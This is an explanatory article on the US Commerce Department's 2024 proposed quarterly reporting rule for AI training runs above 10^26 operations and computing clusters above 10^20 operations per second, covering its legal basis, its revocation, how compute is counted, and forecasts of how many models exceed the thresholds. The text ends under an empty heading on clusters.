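# The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposed reporting thresholds for AI models and computing clusters

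## What would the rule have required, and what became of it?

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys of defence-related industry, proposed a reporting rule for the largest AI projects in the United States. Companies and individuals would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were training an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. BIS wrote the rule to carry out Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. BIS never issued a final rule, so the reports never became compulsory.

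The two numbers measure different things, and some press reports confused them. An operation is one addition or multiplication that a chip performs. The common kind is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which works on numbers with a fractional part, but BIS meant to count operations on whole numbers as well. A counting note in the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, treats multiplying two numbers and adding a third to the result as two operations. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The 10^26 figure, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is such a total, like the distance a car has driven.

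Operations per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast a chip or cluster works. The law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), gave the cluster threshold in the industry's usual unit, as 100 exaflops. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, a share engineers call utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same run would take 29 days. Chips can perform more operations per second at lower numerical precision, which means using fewer bits to store each number.

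### The order and the January 2024 survey

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from two groups. Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" had to report their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

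Biden's order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards for users.

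Nobody can confidently apply the last part of that definition to a model that does not exist yet. Biden therefore told the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied the 10^26 and 10^20 figures as interim thresholds. He also set a lower interim threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. BIS left the biological models to a separate survey.

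The order relied for its legal force on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers to ensure American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, and expressly includes information for studies of the industrial base. Executive Order 13603 had delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department had passed it on to BIS. The bureau already had regulations for such studies in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the AI rule would have joined them as section 702.7. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), published on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts, described Biden's instruction as a directive to develop a mandatory industrial base survey.

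BIS first used the power for AI without a new rule. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event at Stanford's Hoover Institution. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), she said the administration would use the DPA to make companies disclose models trained with a significant amount of computing power, and the companies would also have to describe their safety testing. The news site MeriTalk later called the survey a pilot for the proposed rule.

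The survey reached only the companies BIS already knew about, and only once, although Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis". The proposed rule would have required companies to report on fixed dates without being asked. Those that had answered in January would have had to report only additions and changes.

### How section 702.7 would have worked

The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which BIS defined as American citizens, lawful permanent residents, any entity organised under US law together with its foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. An American company would therefore have had to report a training run that it carried out in a data centre abroad. A company organised abroad that rented a cluster in Texas seems to fall outside the wording, because the clause about location covers only individuals. Elsewhere in section 4.2, Biden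 had told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who use their machines to train large models. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the department had a draft of that separate rule by late January 2024. The reporting duty would have covered organisations of any size, and universities, research centres and non-profit groups all counted as companies.

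Two "applicable activities" would have triggered a report. The first was conducting any AI training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning as well as the initial, largest stage. The second was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with machines connected by fast networking.

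That last phrase is a little narrower than the wording of Biden's order, which covered anyone who possesses such a cluster. An owner who had bought the machines years earlier and changed nothing might have argued that the duty did not apply. BIS's explanatory text suggests otherwise, because BIS expected companies that "have developed" large clusters to file. A final rule would have needed to settle whether such owners had to report.

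A covered person with an applicable activity would first have emailed a notice to BIS. Notices would have been due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to include activities planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit it, and another 14 each time BIS found it still incomplete. The company would have had seven days to answer any follow-up questions clarifying an answer, and the proposal expressly allowed it to request more time only for these.

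For seven quarters after a notification, a company with nothing new to report would have had to email BIS each quarter to confirm that. If a company had notified BIS in April 2025 of one large training run and then done nothing else above the thresholds, its last confirmation would have been due in January 2027. After that, it would not have had to report again until it had another applicable activity.

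BIS listed four topics that its questions had to address:

- current and planned work on training dual-use foundation models, with the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owned and possessed the weights of such models, and how they guarded them;
- the results of relevant red-team tests, and the measures the company had taken in response;
- other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about risks to national security.

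The rule's trigger did not quite match its questions. Any training run above 10^26 operations would have required a notice, whatever the model was for, but the questions concerned dual-use foundation models. A company that spent 10^26 operations on a specialised system, say for driving cars, would have had to notify BIS and might then have replied that most of the questions did not apply. The mismatch is larger for clusters. Biden wanted to know the location and total computing power of each one, but neither item is on BIS's list, and a cloud provider that trained no models of its own would still have been sent topics about models. BIS kept the list open-ended, so it could have added the missing questions in its instructions to companies. The design still made some sense as a filter, because a company can count operations in advance, whereas deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to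 meet the definition takes judgement, and BIS may have preferred not to leave that to the developer.

The answers would have been confidential. Section 705 bars the government from publishing or disclosing business information from these surveys unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS acknowledged that the material would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

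BIS named no penalties in the proposal, but the DPA makes wilful failure to comply with a demand under section 705 a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of this size, so the main deterrent would have been the threat of prosecution.

BIS estimated that compliance would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

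The rule would not have required companies to obtain a licence, wait for approval or pass a test. A company could have notified BIS of a training run and begun it the same day. Red-teaming would also have remained voluntary under section 702.7, and a developer that had run no tests could have reported that it had no results without breaking the rule.

### Was the Defense Production Act meant for this?

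A serious objection to using the DPA is that Congress wrote it so that the government could get the goods it needs for national defence, and the power to demand information serves that purpose. Whether a commercial chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon looks like a question for a safety regulator, and Congress had not created one for AI. If the president can demand safety test results from AI developers by calling the exercise a study of the industrial base, the same reasoning would seem to apply to almost any industry.

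Officials in the Biden administration gave this objection some support. When the reporting began in January 2024, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That is a reason to regulate a product and has little to do with what the defence industry can supply.

By September BIS had a fuller answer, which takes up much of the proposal in the Federal Register. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to make their equipment more accurate and manoeuvrable. Makers of satellites and radar use them to pick signals out of noise, and cybersecurity firms use them to respond faster to attacks. BIS added that foundation models could improve all of these products, and that other countries are working to build such models into their own arsenals. It therefore concluded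 that the government needs to know how many American companies can build the models, in case it has to stimulate their development. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024) cites this passage as a possible sign of future government funding.

BIS also justified the safety questions on defence grounds. It said it needed to see test results and security practices because the armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably where an accident could kill someone, or on one that an enemy can disable or manipulate. Finally, it argued that adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, and that the defence industry should prepare for this.

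The early steps are persuasive because they describe the kind of knowledge about suppliers that section 705 exists to provide. The section's text is also very broad, applying to any person and leaving the president to decide what is "necessary or appropriate". The DPA also defines national defence to include homeland security and "any directly related activity". The last step is weaker because red-team results on biological weapons are mainly evidence of what the public might do with a model, and only indirect evidence of what the defence industry can make with it.

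The proposed AI rule departed sharply from BIS's other work under section 705. Most of the bureau's surveys ask about employment, finances, production and suppliers. In January 2024 it was also preparing a survey on older types of semiconductor, to find out how much critical American industries depend on chips made in China. BIS described that survey as a way to strengthen the supply chain and reduce the security risks that China poses. The AI rule would have imposed a permanent quarterly reporting duty, with questions about dangerous capabilities. This may have been lawful, but no court ruled on the question because courts normally review only final rules.

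### From final-rule stage to limbo

The public comment period closed on October 11, 2024. BIS apparently meant to go ahead with the reporting rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows it at the "final rule stage" at the end of December in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's regularly published list of the regulations each agency is preparing. BIS did not publish the rule in the about three weeks it had left under Biden.

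On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110 and many of Biden's other orders. On January 23, he issued Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review the actions agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110. Some papers mistakenly attribute the revocation to this second order.

No notice can be found that the review ended in a formal withdrawal of BIS's proposal. The third-party site FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only one Federal Register document, the proposal itself. In September 2025, more than seven months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule at the final stage. The entry was probably a leftover, since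 BIS had based the draft on the revoked order and nothing else suggests that the new administration wanted to finish it.

Later records do not settle the point. The *Regulatory Reform Report* from OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, lists the rulemakings that agencies completed in the 2025 fiscal year, and its only BIS item is a rule on firearms licences. The next Unified Agenda came out in early July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the Commerce Department's part in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The summary does not list the AI reporting rule as active, long-term, completed or withdrawn, but it covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence. Readers can look up the proposal in the agenda under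 RIN 0694-AJ55. Its formal status matters little in practice, because a proposed rule is not binding.

The January 2024 survey did not depend on the proposed rule, and the companies that received it had to answer while Biden's order was in force. There is no public sign that BIS repeated the survey after the order was revoked, or that it released any of its findings. Section 705's confidentiality provision would explain the lack of published answers.

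Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports, along with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its two thresholds. Commerce kept the legal authority to require them. Congress enacted section 705, so a president cannot repeal it, and both the 2012 delegation to Commerce and BIS's general survey regulations predate Biden's order. A later Commerce Secretary could use these powers to send AI developers another mandatory survey, with or without a computing threshold, and would not need a new executive order. This depends mainly on the DPA remaining in force, since most of the act, including section 705, expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

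## Why 10^26 operations and 10^20 operations per second?

Biden's order gave both thresholds without explaining them, and BIS repeated them in its proposal. Neither the White House nor BIS appears to have published a derivation of either number. There is some evidence about the origin of 10^26, because researchers had already suggested the figure in print and officials told reporters what they wanted the threshold to do. There is little evidence about the origin of 10^20 beyond what arithmetic suggests.

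### Where 10^26 came from

In July 2023, nearly four months before Biden signed the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose models. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. An appendix discusses how a regulator could decide which models to cover before developers train them. One simple option it describes is to cover any foundation model trained with more than some amount of computing power, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". Developers can calculate that total in advance, and those that reach it can probably afford to comply.

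Later, the appendix used the same number for a possible exemption. Models trained with fewer than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" could fall outside the rules altogether, so that small and academic developers would be certain of their status. A footnote put the computing cost of such a run at close to or above $100 million. But the paper made no definite recommendation and did not claim that danger begins at 10^26. It said that no general model had yet shown sufficiently dangerous abilities.

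Officials gave a practical reason for the choice. According to CIO Dive, a senior administration official said the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was meant for the next generation of models. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, heard much the same from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who had attended a White House briefing. (CIO Dive mistakenly gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A machine that fast would need about 100 billion H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time.)

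The most capable public model in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, but the research organisation Epoch AI estimated it at 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown fivefold in the 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, reaching 10^26 operations around the middle of 2024. This fits what officials said about the next generation of models.

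Officials therefore probably wanted a round number somewhat above GPT-4's training compute, and 10^26 was the first power of ten that qualified. They may well have taken it from Anderljung and colleagues, but no public document shows this. A letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website criticises the think tank RAND for its influence on the order. It cites a Politico report that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4, which contains the thresholds. This does not show who chose the numbers or why.

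Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published the day after the signing, called the threshold arbitrary. This is fair in that no experiment favoured 10^26 over, say, 5 × 10^25. Officials also had no precedent to copy, since the order contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The European Union later chose 10^25 for its AI Act, low enough to cover models that already existed. Heim and Koessler describe the American approach as aiming above the frontier, which concentrates on the few models most likely to have unfamiliar abilities but risks missing dangerous ones below the threshold. In September 2024 BIS still believed that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it kept the number.

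### How to count the operations

A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run before starting it. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore 6 × parameters × training tokens.

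Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta disclosed both inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is 38 per cent of the threshold. To pass 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Some other models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each token, so the formula counts only their active parameters.

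BIS's counting note is consistent with this formula. Without the note, a developer could have counted each multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, and put Llama's total at 1.9 × 10^25.

When a developer keeps the inputs secret, outsiders can estimate the total by multiplying the cluster's maximum speed by the length of the run and the utilisation. *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis by Patel and Nishball (2024) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. It puts that cluster's maximum at 6.28 × 10^18 operations per second and the training compute at 2.15 × 10^25 operations, which implies a utilisation of 40 to 44 per cent.

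Chips also do work that the formula leaves out. They repeat some calculations to save memory, and after a hardware failure they may have to redo everything since the last saved copy of the model. BIS did not say whether these extra operations would count. Heim and Koessler say there is no standard way to measure training compute, but consider the details unimportant while the compute used in the largest runs quadruples every year. They are surely right for most models, but counting the extra operations could push a run planned at 9 × 10^25 operations over the threshold.

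Fine-tuning creates a larger uncertainty. In the White House text of the order, the threshold applies to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which suggests adding up all the operations used to train the model. BIS applied it to "any AI model training run". Suppose a company used 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, the initial stage, and 4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning some months later. The model would have crossed the order's threshold, but the company could have argued to BIS that neither run did. BIS might have replied that the two stages count as one run because its definition of training includes both. The new wording is clearer for a small firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model, because the firm's own run would fall far below 10^26.

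In 2024 it rarely mattered whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computing as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the count. Developers have since begun to use far more computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, so the wording would matter more today.

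### What a run of 10^26 operations cost

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. Clark assumed H100 chips running at 8-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, rented at $2 an hour each. Each chip would perform 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark added 50 per cent for bugs and failures, which brought the total to $104 million. With A100s at 16-bit precision, the run would have cost $119 million before that allowance.

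Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million, assuming a slightly lower rent. Their figure covers only the final large run, not salaries or earlier experiments. They also cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that trend has held through December 2026, Clark's $69 million run would now cost just under $30 million.

### A reconstruction of the cluster number

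Officials seem not to have explained publicly why they chose 10^20 operations per second. The simplest explanation is that they wanted to know about any machine that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A machine running at a full 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 29 days.

The order offers some support for this. Its instructions on foreign customers of American cloud providers combined the two figures in a single test, which covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 per second. The drafters evidently thought of the numbers as a pair. They may still have chosen the second because it was round and well above the speed of existing machines. It was about 16 times the speed of the cluster that Patel and Nishball attribute to GPT-4.

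The threshold of 10^20 operations per second was too high to cover every cluster that could train a reportable model. A company willing to wait 90 days, about as long as GPT-4 is thought to have taken to train, could perform 10^26 operations on a cluster with a third of the threshold speed.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or 100 exaflops, depends heavily on numerical precision. Patel and Nishball calculate that 100,000 H100s have a maximum speed of 99 exaflops at 16-bit precision and 198 at 8-bit. For newer chips at 4-bit precision, heise online's *Zettascale10* gives the planned speed of an Oracle cluster as 16,000 exaflops from 800,000 chips. At that rate, 5,000 chips would reach the threshold.

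| Chip | Precision | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | about 320,000 |
| H100 | 16-bit | about 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | about 50,500 |
| Chips in Oracle's planned cluster | 4-bit | about 5,000, or 10,000 if Oracle's figure assumes sparsity |

If half the numbers in a model are zeros, arranged in a suitable pattern, Nvidia's chips can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time, a technique called sparsity. Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations per second, assumes sparsity. Clark halved the figure because training generally cannot use sparsity, and remarked that the data sheet does not explain this.

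### The missing precision

Neither Biden nor BIS specified a precision for the cluster threshold. A company with 60,000 H100s would have been well below it at 16-bit precision, with 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and above it at 8-bit, with 1.2 × 10^20. BIS's proposal refers to a cluster's "theoretical maximum", which suggests the fastest precision its chips offer, but adds "for AI training", which suggests a precision that developers use to train models. When BIS wrote the proposal, 16-bit was common and some developers had moved to 8-bit, including Inflection, according to Clark. If developers adopt 4-bit training, the same threshold could cover a cluster of 5,000 to 10,000 chips.

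BIS's export controls on AI chips already adjusted for precision. Those rules multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets almost exactly the same score at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. BIS could have set the cluster threshold in the same way, or specified a precision.

The 10^26 threshold does not have this ambiguity, because a multiplication counts as one operation however many bits it uses. However, reaching the total costs less money at lower precision, because the same chips perform more operations per hour.

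### What BIS changed

BIS kept the two headline numbers but rewrote several of the conditions around them.

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
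| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |

Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, described the new cluster threshold as higher than the order's because of the networking figure. But dropping the location condition widened the category.

Networking speed, in gigabits per second (Gbit/s), is the rate at which a link between machines can carry data. Patel and Nishball report that builders of H100 clusters generally give each chip a 400 Gbit/s connection for training, while the general-purpose networks that load data often run at 100 or 200 Gbit/s. Raising the reporting threshold to 300 Gbit/s would therefore have exempted groups of machines with only ordinary connections, while still covering most clusters that companies build specially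 for AI.

The 300 Gbit/s threshold might also have exempted some real training clusters. According to Patel and Nishball, Google trains its largest models on several groups of chips connected only by the general-purpose network, although Google's is faster than most. Each group has at most 8,960 chips. If the links between groups ran below 300 Gbit/s, BIS would have had to treat each group as a separate cluster, and a group could have reached 10^20 operations per second only if its chips were about 11 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision.

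The location change would have closed a gap in the order. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts of power, and Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that no single data centre building could supply that much to a new cluster. Companies were spreading such clusters across several buildings on one campus. Under the order, an owner could have claimed that each building was a separate data centre that fell short of 10^20 operations per second. BIS's version would have covered the whole campus if the links were fast enough. It might also have covered clusters that span several sites, like the one Oracle plans. But BIS kept the phrase "data center networking", and an owner could have argued that this doesn't include a cable between two cities.

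Adding "without sparsity" would have exempted clusters that reach 10^20 operations per second only on advertised figures that assume sparsity. For example, 30,000 H100s at 8-bit precision perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second according to Nvidia's data sheet, but half that without sparsity. The order's reference to capacity "for training AI" arguably excluded the higher figure already, but BIS's wording would have prevented a dispute about it.

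Leaving out the biological models would have made a big difference to small developers. At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which many universities and start-ups can afford. Under the proposed rule, these developers would not have had to report quarterly unless they also crossed 10^26. BIS did not explain the decision, but there were reasons to handle these models separately. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense in biology, because there was little evidence on how the abilities of specialised biological tools grow with computing power, and because data quality matters much more for these tools than for general models.

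## How many models, companies and clusters crossed the thresholds?

In September 2024 BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Its notice in the Federal Register describes all of them as well-resourced technology companies. BIS also believed that virtually every model in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, citing a list of large models that Epoch AI had published in April. It relied on these public estimates although it had surveyed the developers itself in January. An estimate of zero to 15 is very wide for an agency that had the survey answers. BIS may have wanted to avoid revealing anything confidential, or it may have been unsure which clusters to count, since it had not specified a numerical precision.

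BIS counted companies, which doesn't tell us how many models or clusters they had. Most later public counts are of released models, but the rule would have applied to training runs, including those planned for the next six months and those whose models the developer never released. Clusters have to be counted separately because a cloud provider can own several without training any models.

BIS's range for the number of companies probably left out some that would have had to report. For example, a developer planning its first training run above 10^26 operations for January 2025 would not yet have crossed a threshold in September 2024, but would have had to notify BIS. BIS expected the number of companies to grow over the next few years, and said Commerce could limit the growth by updating the thresholds.

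### The first models above 10^26

Public estimates support what BIS believed about models. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that training Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took 5 × 10^25 operations. In their data, training all of that year's notable models took a total of 1.35 × 10^26 operations, not much more than the threshold for a single run. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was still well below the threshold.

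Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is the first model above 10^26 operations in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from outside xAI. Trump had revoked the order a month before the release. By April, according to Kumar and Manning, two publicly available models were above 10^26, and about 30 were above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

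Grok-3's training run probably passed 10^26 operations while the order was still in force, although the model was released after the revocation. Musk announced in early January 2025 that xAI had finished pre-training it. xAI's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, started with 100,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about a month. If BIS had finished its rule by the end of 2024, xAI's notice would have been due on January 15, five days before the revocation and about a month before the public could use the model.

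### Two forecasts from 2025

In spring 2025, two groups forecast how many models would exceed 10^26 operations. Both used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important.

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from the developer's spending on hardware, the operations per second each dollar would buy and the length of the run. If recent trends continued, the largest run would grow about 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then assumed that the sizes of other training runs, relative to the largest, would follow roughly the same pattern as in 2010 to 2024, and that the number of notable models published would grow by 18 per cent a year. Finally, it drew models at random from this distribution and counted those above the threshold.

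The paper also includes two more extreme scenarios. In the conservative one, spending on the largest cluster levels off and reaches only $30 billion by 2030, and just three models a year use more than a tenth of the computing of the largest run. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models use more than a tenth of the computing of the largest run.

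Kumar and Manning started with the total amount of computing used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent for models released in the following two years. They divided this among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold increase in model size came with a roughly tenfold increase in the total computing used for models of that size. They also assumed a share for the largest single training run, which had taken 46 per cent of the total in 2020 and 15 per cent in 2022. A smaller share leaves more computing for other runs of similar size.

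| Forecast of models above 10^26 | Date | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's low and high figures come from its two scenarios, while Kumar and Manning's are the ends of a 90 per cent confidence interval. Epoch AI also projected about 10 models by 2026. If its median count grew at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it would reach about 118 at the end of 2028. That is almost 50 per cent higher than Kumar and Manning's median, but well within their range. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so any errors in it affect both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

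The two groups also had to decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts only models that involve a new training run, which excludes later versions that a developer makes by further training. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, so the two count as one. Kumar and Manning count released models in the same database but leave out versions that other companies adapt.

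Neither forecast predicts how many runs companies would have reported to BIS. Both include models that foreign companies train abroad, most of which the rule would not have covered, and both leave out runs that never lead to a public model. Commerce could have limited the number of reportable runs by raising the threshold as models grew. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

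### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Counts of models trained with more than 10^26 operations depend mostly on outside estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates had typically been too high. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote on X that many of the models had used far fewer than that, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

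This is better evidence than any outside estimate, because Anthropic knows what it spent. But the company gave no figure for any particular model, and "most" is consistent with several models being above the threshold.

The statement apparently covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification by McCandlish that says so. If Anthropic had meant pre-training alone, some of the models could still have exceeded 10^26 in total.

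Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of how much computing AI companies use, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26. Nesov had previously estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to pre-train the models in its smaller Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested that the true figure might be about a quarter of that. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, shows how this could happen. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens:

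6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 operations

The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

Neither set of inputs comes from Anthropic. Nesov infers them partly from what the company seems to earn on each model after paying for the chips that run it. Both sets are reasonable guesses about size and data, but one puts the models at three times the threshold and the other puts the same models below it.

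Any outside count that includes secretive developers has this problem. If every estimate were four times too high, the true count would lag about 11 months behind the estimated one, because the largest runs are growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's median projection for the start of 2027 would then fall from about 30 models to slightly more than 10, its projection for the start of 2026. Applying a fourfold correction to every developer is probably too much, because Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show whether estimates for OpenAI, Google or xAI are also too high. Until more developers publish their compute totals, a reasonable guess for December 2026 is between 10 and 30 released models worldwide.

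The higher forecasts may also prove wrong because they assume that the biggest training runs keep growing, but developers do not always use more computing for a new model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI focused on additional training of a smaller model. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. If other companies also managed this, the count could level off.

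### Training runs the public doesn't see

BIS would have received notices about training runs whether or not the models were released. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. OpenAI has published similar data on an unreleased model from November. A count of released models would exclude all four, though it isn't clear whether any of them exceeded 10^26 operations.

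On the other hand, several releases can come from one large run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pre-training loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's chart. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so identical values suggest that Anthropic pre-trained one model and then improved it in later stages. Counting product names would give three models, but Epoch AI's method would probably give one. If a similar family of models had been above the threshold, BIS would have expected a notice about the original run, but not necessarily about the later stages.

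Planned runs widen the gap further. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. In the reply to backslashN, Nesov gives January 2027 as the new start date and guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 15 times the threshold. Under BIS's schedule, the notice due on October 15, 2026 would have covered plans up to the middle of April 2027. Anthropic would therefore have reported the run about three months before training, if it had already planned it by then. Public counts will not include the model until some time after training begins.

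### Clusters above 10^20 operations per second

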